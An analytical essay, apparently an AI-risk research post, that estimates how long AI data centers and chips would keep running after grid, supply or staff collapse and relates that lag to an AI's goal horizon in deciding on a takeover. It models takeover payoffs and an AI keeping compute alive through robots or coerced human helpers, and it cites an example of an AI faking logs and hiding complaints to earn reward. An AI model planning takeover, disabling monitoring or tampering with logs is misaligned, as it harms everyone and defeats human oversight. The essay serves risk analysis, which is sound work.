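### If the grid fails but people remain

This estimate assumes a grid that fails everywhere and stays down. Real blackouts usually end before these limits matter much. *The 2003 Northeast Blackout* reports that 50 million people lost power for up to two days. A site with 48 hours of diesel could have run throughout.

Half the fleet would then depend on stored diesel, which lasts about 12 to 72 hours at full load. Operators who switched off almost half their chips could nearly double that time, so the full range is 12 hours to six days. The fuel seems most likely to last about two days.

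Diesel deliveries would help some sites, but probably not half the fleet. If AI sites draw 20 gigawatts in total, they would burn about 34 million gallons of diesel a day, or 4,500 large tanker loads. Having people around doesn't guarantee repairs. Marqusee and Stringer note that some emergency support contracts limit when crews have to respond.

It would be much easier to keep one large cluster running. A hundred thousand chips in NVL72 racks need about 200 megawatts with efficient cooling, which takes 45 tanker loads of fuel a day. A government that cared enough could probably supply that for months or connect the site to a dam. A small generator or some solar panels would be enough for a single machine, and the limit would be the age of the hardware.

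### If chips and parts stop arriving

With power and staff in place, the failure rate of GPUs matters most. The measured rates of 3% to 9% a year imply that half the GPUs would still work after 7 to 23 years if technicians could reuse every working one. If GPUs are soldered in pairs, only half the pairs would still work after 3.7 years at the 9% rate. A reasonable range for the time until half the GPUs are unusable is 4 to 20 years. Spare memory might not save many GPUs, since Cui and colleagues found that GPU memory went over 30 times longer between errors than other GPU hardware.

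The last cluster and the last machine depend on how quickly old chips wear out. Engineers often describe this with a Weibull curve, which NIST recommends for its flexibility:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*c*)^*γ*)

Here *c* sets the time scale and *γ* sets how the failure rate changes with age. The rate is constant when *γ* is 1 and rises when *γ* is larger. The table assumes 10 million chips, half of which fail within 7.3 years.

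| Chips still working | Constant failure rate (*γ* = 1) | Rate rises with age (*γ* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 7.3 years | 7.3 years |
| 100,000 | 49 years | 14 years |
| One | 175 years | 21 years |

The columns match at 7.3 years but differ eightfold for the last chip. For the oldest chips, the right-hand column is more believable because electronics age. But it may understate early failures, because it has only about 5% of chips failing in the first three years, compared with 25% in the left-hand column. For a cluster of soldered pairs, the right-hand column's 14 years would shrink to about 11. All the cluster estimates assume technicians could gather the surviving chips in one place and make them work together.

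### If staff vanish everywhere

In this case, power plants, pipelines and data centers all lose their workers at once. Una's middle guess for how long the grid would last is about 24 hours. If sites' diesel supplies are spread evenly between 24 and 72 hours, half the fleet would stop within about three days. Sites could stop after as little as 16 hours, if the grid fails after four hours and the diesel lasts 12, or run for as long as six days, if the grid and the diesel each last 72 hours. National Geographic also expects most unattended diesel generators to last no more than one or two days without fuel deliveries and oil checks.

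The last large cluster could run longer by cutting its load. If a gigawatt site with enough diesel for 72 hours at full load cut its power to 200 megawatts as soon as the grid failed, its fuel would in theory last 15 days, or 16 counting the day on the grid. If no site cut its load, the last cluster might be one with its own gas plant, which could run for up to a week. A cluster on a hydroelectric island might run for several weeks, so the range is one to six weeks.

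The turbines at a gas site would probably outlast their gas by a wide margin. xAI set up as many as 35 turbines to get its Colossus site running quickly, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. If a reduced load needed 20 of them, and each had a mean time to failure of 3,250 hours, the plant could carry that load for

3,250 × (1/20 + 1/21 + … + 1/35) ≈ 1,950 hours

or more than eleven weeks on average. The pipeline would lose pressure long before then.

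To estimate when the last machine stops, assume that 1,000 servers around the world have the model's weights in local storage and run on their own solar panels, each with one inverter and one battery. The power supply has a mean time to failure of about 5,700 hours. A server that fails at IBM's rate of 2% a month lasts about 36,000 hours on average. The average time until either the power supply or the server fails is about 4,900 hours, or nearly seven months. At that rate, there is an even chance that at least one of the 1,000 machines is still running after four years. If no such machines exist when the staff vanish, the four-year estimate is far too long.

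| | Grid fails, people remain | Parts stop, power and staff remain | Staff vanish everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the fleet | 12 hours to 6 days, probably about 2 days | 4 to 20 years, probably about 7 | 16 hours to 6 days, probably about 3 days |
| Last large cluster | Months to years | 11 to 50 years | 1 to 6 weeks, probably about 2 |
| Last machine | Decades | 20 years to perhaps a century | 1 to 10 years, probably about 4 |
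| Measured inputs | Fuel use; generator failures | GPU failures over a few years, with repair crews present | Fuel use; failures of generators, servers and large solar equipment |
| Assumed inputs | Typical fuel stocks; total power of AI sites; how many deliveries arrive | Number of chips; aging; how many chips technicians can reuse | How long the grid lasts; fuel stocks; load cuts; number of solar-powered machines |

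### Which inputs matter most

The next table varies one input at a time, assuming staff vanish everywhere. The starting estimates are 3 days for half the fleet, 16 days for the last large cluster and 4 years for the last machine. A dash means little or no change.

| Input and starting value | Changed to | Half the fleet | Last large cluster | Last machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid lasts 24 hours (expert guess) | 4 hours | 2.2 days | 15 days | – |
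| | 72 hours | 5 days | 18 days | – |
| Diesel lasts 24 to 72 hours at full load (assumed) | 12 hours everywhere | 1.5 days | 3.5 days | – |
| Cluster cuts its load to a fifth (assumed) | No cut | – | 4 days | – |
| Generators average 1,100 hours to failure (measured) | 61 hours | 2.3 days | 10 days | – |
| Servers fail at 2% a month (measured, with repairs) | 5% a month | – | – | 3.4 years |
| Solar supply averages 5,700 hours to failure (measured on larger equipment) | 17,100 hours | – | – | 10 years |
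| 1,000 solar-powered machines (assumed) | 10 machines | – | – | 1.5 years |
| No fault stops all the solar machines (assumed) | One does, after 2 years on average | – | – | 1.4 years |

For half the fleet, the biggest uncertainties are how long the grid lasts and how much diesel sites keep. The reliability of well-maintained generators hardly matters. Marqusee and colleagues give a 90% confidence interval of 1,180 to 2,410 hours for the generators' mean time to failure, and moving from one end of that interval to the other changes the result by about half an hour.

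National Geographic reports a 40% failure rate for backup generators, while the PowerSecure records show that fewer than 1% fail to start. The magazine doesn't define its figure, so the records are better evidence. But even if 40% of sites lost power as soon as the grid failed, the time until half the fleet is down would fall only from 3 days to about 2.3 days.

For the last large cluster, cutting the load matters most. If the gigawatt site didn't cut its load for a day because the grid was expected to come back, it would last 12 days instead of 16. If all the large sites ran the same software and it never cut their load, none of them would get the extra time, however many there were.

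How long the last machine keeps running depends mainly on the solar supply and on faults shared by many machines. Having a hundred times as many machines would extend that time only from 4 years to about 6.7. An AI preparing for a collapse would therefore gain more from better batteries and varied designs than from many more copies of the same machine.

When parts stop arriving, how long half the fleet lasts depends most on the GPU failure rate, while how long the last machine lasts depends most on whether that rate rises with age. At a constant failure rate, the last cluster runs for 49 years, and doubling the assumed number of chips adds only about seven years. If the failure rate rises with age, the last cluster runs for 14 years, and doubling the number of chips adds less than one year.

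### Common errors

Some errors come from the tools. Marqusee and colleagues found in 2021 that three widely used programs for designing microgrids left out equipment failures. Other errors come from using data outside the conditions it was collected in. For example, Marqusee and Stringer intended their failure rates for outages of up to two weeks, so applying them to longer outages could introduce error.

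Failure rates from hospitals and military bases may also understate how often failures would occur at an AI site that keeps training models after the grid fails. The head of a microgrid company says in Malik's article that a gigawatt data center uses as much power as Boston, and that half of this demand can come and go within seconds.

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Quoting fuel hours at the wrong load | Hours × megawatts × 70 gallons doesn't match the fuel in the tanks |
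| Using failure rates measured with repair crews present | The survival curve levels off near 99% instead of continuing to fall |
| Counting a generator's idle hours as running time | One generator seems to have a 99% chance of lasting two weeks |
| Counting every GPU error as a dead GPU | The fleet vanishes within days, though real clusters with that error rate run for years |
| Treating backup units as independent | The chance that they all fail comes out below one in a million |
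| Counting one shared cause in several layers | The estimate falls each time someone splits a layer into smaller parts |
| Leaving out a layer | A site runs for three days on diesel with only 12 hours of cooling water |
| Using the average site's lag for the last site | The answer is the same for ten sites as for 10,000 |
| Assuming that old equipment fails no faster than new | Chips or solar panels last for centuries |
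| Starting the clock at the blackout when the trigger was the loss of staff | The answer is too short by however long the grid ran unattended |

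## How short a goal horizon must be for the collapse not to matter

If a collapse would stop an AI's chips after three days, the AI would lose less than 1% of what it values only if the weight it gives to future outcomes halved at least every 11 hours. If the weight halved every month, the AI would lose 93%. These figures assume that the chips stop for good. An AI that could restart them within two months might lose very little, provided it cared about the next ten years.

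### Three times to compare

In an essay on what would lead an AI to seek power, Carlsmith lists an "adequate temporal horizon" among the requirements. The AI has to care about outcomes far enough ahead for it to take over and then use the power it gains. If its only goal is to fetch coffee within five minutes, and it can't take over the world in that time, a takeover won't help. Carlsmith expects many takeover plans to need a fair amount of patience.

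His condition compares the goal horizon, *H*, with the time, *T*, that an AI needs to get what it wants by seizing control. If seizing control also brings down the infrastructure, the lag, *L*, matters too. In the table, all three start when the AI acts, and the infrastructure is assumed to fail at that moment.

| Goal horizon | Effect on the AI's choice |
|---|---|
| *H* is shorter than *T* | Seizing control gains nothing the AI cares about |
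| *H* is between *T* and *L* | Seizing control gains something, and the collapse carries no weight |
| *H* is longer than *L* | The collapse costs the AI whatever it would otherwise have gained between *L* and *H* |

If *T* is one day and *L* is three days, the collapse does not matter to an AI with a horizon between one and three days. If *T* were four days, the middle row would disappear because the chips would stop before the AI gained anything. No horizon would then make the takeover worthwhile, unless the AI could get what it wanted without running.

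The infrastructure may also fail some time after the AI commits itself. If an AI spends 30 days on preparations before the collapse and its chips stop three days after it, the number to compare with *H* is 33 days.

The right value of *L* depends on how much compute the AI needs for its goal. If all staff vanished, half the fleet would be down after about 3 days, the last large cluster after about 16 days and the last machine after about 4 years. An AI that needed only one solar-powered server could therefore care about the next three years and still ignore the collapse, as long as it could count on having that server.

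A horizon longer than *L* doesn't rule out a takeover. Suppose the AI gets one unit of value a day as things are. If it seizes control, it still gets one unit a day until *T*, and then *k* units a day until the chips stop. Seizing control is worth more when

*k* > (*H* − *T*) / (*L* − *T*)

With the same values of one day and three days, an AI with a 30-day horizon would need its daily gain to rise more than 14.5-fold, and an AI with a one-year horizon would need it to rise more than 182-fold.

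### Weights that fade with time

It would be strange to want a sharp time cutoff in an AI's goals. One reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that people would want an AI with a five-minute limit to consider whether it could get a much better coffee one second later, and an AI with a 12-month limit to consider whether it could make far more money in 13.

Discounting replaces the cutoff with a weight that shrinks gradually. If the weight halves every *h* days, an outcome *t* days away has a weight of 2^(−*t*/*h*). For a steady stream of value, the share lost when the chips stop for good at *L* is the total weight after *L* divided by the total weight of the whole future, which comes to

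share lost = 2^(−*L*/*h*)

| Weight halves every | Stop after 3 days | Stop after 16 days | Stop after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 12.5% | 0.002% | Practically 0 |
| Week | 74% | 21% | Practically 0 |
| 30 days | 93% | 69% | Practically 0 |
| Year | 99% | 97% | 6% |
| 10 years | 99.9% | 99.7% | 76% |

To keep the loss below 1%, *h* has to be shorter than *L* divided by 6.64. The limit is 11 hours for a three-day lag, 2.4 days for 16 days, and seven months for four years.

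The 1% is arbitrary, though. With discounting, the loss never reaches zero, so whether the collapse changes the AI's choice depends on how much it would gain first. Using the same *k* as before, seizing control is worth more when

*k* > 1 / (1 − 2^(−(*L* − *T*)/*h*))

If *T* is one day and *L* is three, a takeover must raise the daily gain by a third to be worthwhile for an AI whose weights on future days halve daily. The gain must rise more than 22-fold if the weights halve every 30 days, and 264-fold if they halve every year. A takeover that doubles the daily gain is worthwhile only if *h* is shorter than *L* − *T*, which is two days here.

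Extreme impatience also removes the reason to act. If the weight an AI gives to a gain halves with every hour of delay, a gain 24 hours away has about one seventeen-millionth of the weight of the same gain now. Almost any immediate loss or risk would outweigh it.

At the other extreme, a LessWrong commenter suggested that a rational AI's discount rate should match something real, such as the global real interest rate. At 3% a year, the weight the AI gives to future outcomes would halve about every 23 years. Even if its compute kept running for four years after the collapse, the AI would lose 89% of what it values.

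Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, uses discounting to ask when a powerful AI would leave people able to produce. In one version of the model, people can neither punish the AI nor escape from it. It can take everything now, which gains it *G*, but then people produce less and it gets only *r* in each later period. Or it can take a moderate amount, *R*, in every period, like a tax. If *δ* is the weight of the next period relative to this one, taxing is at least as good when

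*δ* ≥ (*G* − *R*) / (*G* − *r*)

Suppose *G* is 10, *R* is 4, *r* is 1 and each period lasts 30 days. Taxing is then better than taking everything for an AI if the weight it gives to future gains halves no faster than every 51 days. If taking everything also stopped the chips before the next period, *r* would be zero and the limit would fall to 41 days. The collapse therefore gives somewhat less patient AIs a reason for restraint too.

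Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and people can back it up. These are weak reasons, because having no natural lifespan doesn't make an AI care about the future, and a backup can't run without chips.

### When the compute fades or the lag is uncertain

If power and cooling stayed on while hardware slowly wore out, the AI would lose its compute gradually. Suppose its gains are proportional to running compute, which halves every *d* days. Then

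share lost = *h* / (*h* + *d*)

At a failure rate of 3% a month, half the servers are still running after 23 months. An AI that halves the weight it gives to future outcomes for each month of delay would lose 1/24, or about 4%, of their total weighted value. The loss rises to 34% if the weight halves every year and 84% if it halves every ten years.

Even such an impatient AI loses 4% because the gradual losses begin immediately. If it instead faced a complete stop after 23 months, it would lose only about one part in eight million.

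If the AI doesn't know *L*, it has to average the shares it would lose at each possible lag. Averaging the lags first gives the wrong answer. Suppose the lag is equally likely to be one day or 30 days, and the weights halve every week. The AI would lose 91% or 5%, an average of 48%, but using the average lag of 15.5 days would give 22%. For a given average lag, uncertainty always increases the expected loss, because stopping earlier than average adds more to the loss than stopping later by the same amount removes.

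*H* and *L* must also be measured on the same clock. Carlsmith's earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), warns that an AI might get around a limit on its horizon by stopping and starting its internal clock. If a three-day horizon counted only running time, an AI on a server that ran on solar power for four hours a day could care about events up to 18 calendar days away.

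### Goals that end with the episode

An AI that wants only the reward from its current episode has a goal horizon that ends when the episode does. The collapse doesn't matter to it if the time left in the episode is shorter than the time its site would keep running after the collapse. For example, an AI six hours into an eight-hour episode has a horizon of two hours.

AI companies seldom publish how long their training episodes last in real time. A model that writes 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at 50 tokens a second takes 33 minutes, or longer if it has to wait for software tests or web searches. Thompson quotes Anthropic as saying in 2025 that its coding agent could work continuously for "several hours". Anthropic later reported runs of more than 30 hours. Some runs in 2026 are probably longer.

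Even the low estimate is that half the fleet would keep running for 16 hours if all staff vanished. An episode with a few hours left would therefore probably end before the chips stopped. A 30-hour run might finish at a typical site, but a week-long run usually wouldn't. Single sites can fail much earlier, for example if the cooling doesn't restart after a voltage dip.

A deployment run isn't necessarily an episode in Carlsmith's sense. A model trained in two-hour episodes might later work for a week on a customer's project, and nobody can infer its goal horizon from either duration.

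The AI also needs something to record its reward. A program on the same cluster would probably last about as long as the AI. If the program runs at another site, both sites and the link between them have to keep working. If each of the three has a 90% chance of lasting until the end of the episode, and failures are independent, the reward has a 73% chance of arriving. A grid failure could stop both sites at once, so the failures may not be independent.

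If a person has to score the work, the reward ends as soon as everyone dies, however long the chips run. But an AI that wanted only a high number in a file, rather than its raters' approval, could perhaps write the number itself, as long as the file lasted until the episode ended.

For most episodes that last hours, *T* is probably a bigger obstacle than the collapse, because a takeover that takes weeks gains the AI nothing before the episode ends. But a smaller action, such as disabling a monitoring system, might take much less time, and it could damage infrastructure as a side effect. Carlsmith also points out that the necessary timescales might shrink rapidly if AI progress is very fast when an AI is considering a takeover.

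### METR's time horizon

METR's "time horizon" differs from a goal horizon because it measures how hard a task is. METR rates a task by how long a human expert would take to do it, as Cotra explains in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). A model's time horizon at 50% reliability is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts 50% time horizons of "years to decades" by the end of 2026 on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, which a model working 200 times as fast as a person would finish in ten hours. That model might not care about anything that happened afterward, while a model that failed at a one-hour task could still care about next year.

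The time horizon is better evidence about *T*. A model that can do a year's skilled work in a day could probably carry out many plans sooner, even if its goals stayed the same.

### Does a short horizon remove the motive?

Heninger answered the worry about short-term goals by saying that an AI without long-term goals has less reason to seize resources. This has some merit. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* suggests that short-horizon (or myopic) AIs are more likely than others to give up a given kind of power once they have finished with it.

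*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) finds a similar pattern in AI systems that can influence what people want. With a short horizon, the AI may have too little time to gain back what it gave up to influence them. A longer horizon can also make more kinds of influence possible.

But the same paper cites examples of systems that look only one step ahead but still have an incentive to influence people. It also cites a suggestion that a longer horizon can remove some of these incentives. An incentive to cause a collapse would fit that suggestion, since an AI has a reason to avoid a collapse only if its horizon is longer than the lag.

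Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), mathematically defines an agent's power in a situation as, roughly, how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. If the agent ignores everything beyond the next step and its moves have predictable results, the moves that leave it with the most power are those that lead to the situations with the most immediate options. An agent that values later rewards as much as immediate ones keeps at least as much power by staying put as by making any other move, because it can always move later. A short horizon therefore changes which actions gain power but doesn't eliminate all of them.

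Heninger's reply works best against slow, large-scale takeovers, where *T* is longer than *H*. It is weaker against an AI that could get something valuable within hours.

Another objection is that an AI with short-term goals may be hard to produce. In one LessWrong discussion, a commenter argued that long-term thinking is useful for almost anything, and that nobody knows how to separate thinking about the distant future from caring about it. The commenter expected most programs that thought about the distant future to care about it too. The other side imagined an AI that would always take one paperclip now over a hundred in a minute. The first commenter agreed that such an AI was possible but thought it "very unnatural".

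This argument rests mostly on intuition. Current models can write a five-year plan when asked, but this shows only that they can think that far ahead.

A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum described a more specific way that training could lengthen an AI's horizon. Suppose a company rewards an AI for software that seems to work, and the AI learns to hide complaints and fake the logs. Weeks later the company notices and trains the AI not to do this. That could teach the AI to avoid tampering, but it could also favor an AI that cares about results weeks away and tampers only in ways the company won't discover.

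The commenter's example starts with 5% of AIs having long-term goals and 95% having short-term goals. If the short-term AIs tamper whenever they can, training selects against them. Suppose each round of corrections removes half of the short-term AIs and none of the long-term ones. After five rounds, 63% of the remaining AIs would have long-term goals, and after ten rounds 98% would. Training adjusts one model rather than selecting among many, so the arithmetic only illustrates which way training pushes.

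The commenter put the chance of a significant tampering problem at about 40% with roughly the methods of the time, and called this a wild guess. Someone who wrote the post under discussion replied that businesses would have to ignore the problem. They might not ignore it, because an AI that fakes its logs hurts the company using it.

Companies also want to train for longer horizons so that AIs can finish long projects. Carlsmith notes that this doesn't require unlimited horizons. An AI trained to maximize profit over a year needn't care about profit for the rest of time. But even a one-year horizon is over a hundred times as long as a three-day lag. Training that makes an AI patient enough to want a takeover would usually also give it a reason to avoid a collapse that stopped its chips.

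Such an AI might wait until it had its own robots and power plants. According to one LessWrong answer, waiting risks people shutting the AI down or launching a rival, while acting early risks leaving it unable to build what it needs. If the chance of losing its position is 10% a year, a five-year wait carries a 41% risk. An AI that didn't discount the future would still prefer to wait if acting now meant a 50% risk of never getting the power back on, but not if that risk were 30%.

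### Rebuilding before the chips stop

An AI could also escape the cost of a collapse by restoring its power supply. Suppose its chips stop at *L* and start again at a later time, *B*. It then loses only the value between the two:

share lost = 2^(−*L*/*h*) − 2^(−*B*/*h*)

| Weight halves every | Stop for good after 3 days | Stop after 3 days, restart after 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 12.5% | 12.5% |
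| Week | 74% | 74% |
| 30 days | 93% | 68% |
| Year | 99% | 10% |
| 10 years | 99.9% | 1% |

With a restart, moderately patient AIs, whose weights halve every week or month, lose the most. A very patient AI loses little from a 57-day gap but much more from a failed restart. If the AI in the bottom row had a 10% chance of never restarting, its expected loss would rise from 1% to about 11%. This is Heninger's point about gambling on untested skills. A restart also requires something that works during the gap, such as robots with their own batteries and solar panels.

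In the thread where Jurkovic and Gwern argued about "soon after", another commenter thought rebuilding would be quick. They argued that software progress would probably be at its fastest ever by the time an AI could kill everyone. The AI would then need at most a few more doublings of compute efficiency before it could build robots or nanomachines, and those doublings would take only weeks to months.

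Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. At tenfold a year, efficiency doubles about every 3.6 months, so three doublings take 11 months. At threefold a year, they take almost two years. If the last large cluster ran for 16 days after the collapse, even the tenfold rate would improve efficiency by only 11%. Three doublings in 16 days would require progress about 21 times as fast as the tenfold rate.

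Some researchers think software progress could accelerate greatly once AIs do the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether this could happen with a constant amount of hardware. Skeptics expect physical limits on making hardware to slow the acceleration. After a collapse, the amount of hardware would shrink, with half the fleet probably stopping within days.

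The fast-rebuilding argument is therefore more convincing if the AI already has robots, and its author expected an AI to have some before it could kill everyone. Jurkovic went further and thought a takeover would probably come after hundreds of thousands of human-level robots were working in factories, or after an AI had built nanomachines.

Another commenter replied that a few robots wouldn't be enough, because the AI would have to maintain chip factories and the industries that supply them with things like ultrapure water and silicon. The commenter added that easy self-replicating nanotechnology would solve this, but that anyone assuming it should say so. The first commenter answered that better software would probably let the AI manage without many new chips until it was advanced enough to make them easily.

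Full self-sufficiency requires factories, but chips are the last thing the AI would run out of. It would have days or weeks to secure power and perhaps months to start servicing the cooling. Unrepaired servers could last one to five years, and a stock of spare GPUs might last longer. At first, the most important robots would be those that can keep a power source running.

Byrnes thinks that even the chip industry could be much simpler than today's. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using some of the most complicated machines in the world. An AI could draw the circuits with electron beams instead. Those machines are far easier to build but very slow, so it might need millions of them, in warehouses covering square kilometers. He grants that running such an industry would take an AI a long time, but thinks it could wait.

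The commenter who had estimated the AI would last two weeks thought rebuilding would take at least 300 to 3,000 years after most takeovers, because easily reached resources would be scarcer and the AI would have little compute. They gave no calculation for this range and later conceded Byrnes's solar-powered case.

Byrnes's plan also depends on robots making robots. Another commenter suspected that each generation would be less reliable and less precise than the last. To maintain the population, each robot has to build one working replacement before it wears out. A robot that lasts 20 weeks and takes five weeks to build another can build four. If each new generation lasts only 70% as long and works 70% as fast as the one before, the third generation, counting the original robots as the first, builds slightly fewer than one replacement each, and the population starts to shrink.

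### Cotra and Lee on robots

Cotra and Lee disagree about when robots will be able to do all the necessary work. That is a separate question from how fast an AI could rebuild after a collapse, but it affects the answer, because the AI would have to start with the robots that already existed. Cotra guesses that the current AI population depends on tens of millions of people.

Cotra believes that AI limits robots more than their hardware does. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful almost immediately. She estimates that factories make roughly 10,000 humanoid robots a year. If production doubled every year for ten years, they would make about 10 million in the tenth year and about 20 million in total. That would fit her ten-year forecast if one robot could replace one person.

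Lee's main doubts are about durability and repair. He gives the example of a robot that must return to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. If every robot failed after a week and nobody repaired it, production of 10 million a year would keep only about 200,000 working at any time. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or more cheap, repairable robots.

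He bases this partly on Starship's delivery robots, which he saw working well on a university campus six years earlier and expected to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Sidewalk deliveries may be a poor guide to what an AI or a government would do if robots were a high priority, because low profits could explain much of the delay. The repair problem would remain, and a collapse would make it worse, since the factory that makes replacement elbow motors might be gone too.

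Cotra and Lee also discuss a route without humanoid robots. Cotra thinks superintelligent AIs could direct laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it might take decades. An AI that already had such machines could rebuild quickly, but one that had to invent them after a collapse would probably run out of power first.

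An AI might instead keep some people alive to do the physical work. Lee agrees that people wearing cameras and earpieces could one day carry out an AI's instructions, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. But he thinks a whole society run this way would need tens of millions of people. Cotra wants to know when that number might fall to thousands or hundreds, because an AI could then rely on a small group of coerced or willing helpers.

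Keeping one cluster running for a few years should take far fewer people than sustaining a whole economy. A few hundred skilled workers might be enough to run a dam and a neighboring data center, if they had food and a good stock of spare parts. *L* for that cluster could then be years instead of weeks, and an AI that cared only about the next few months could ignore the collapse.
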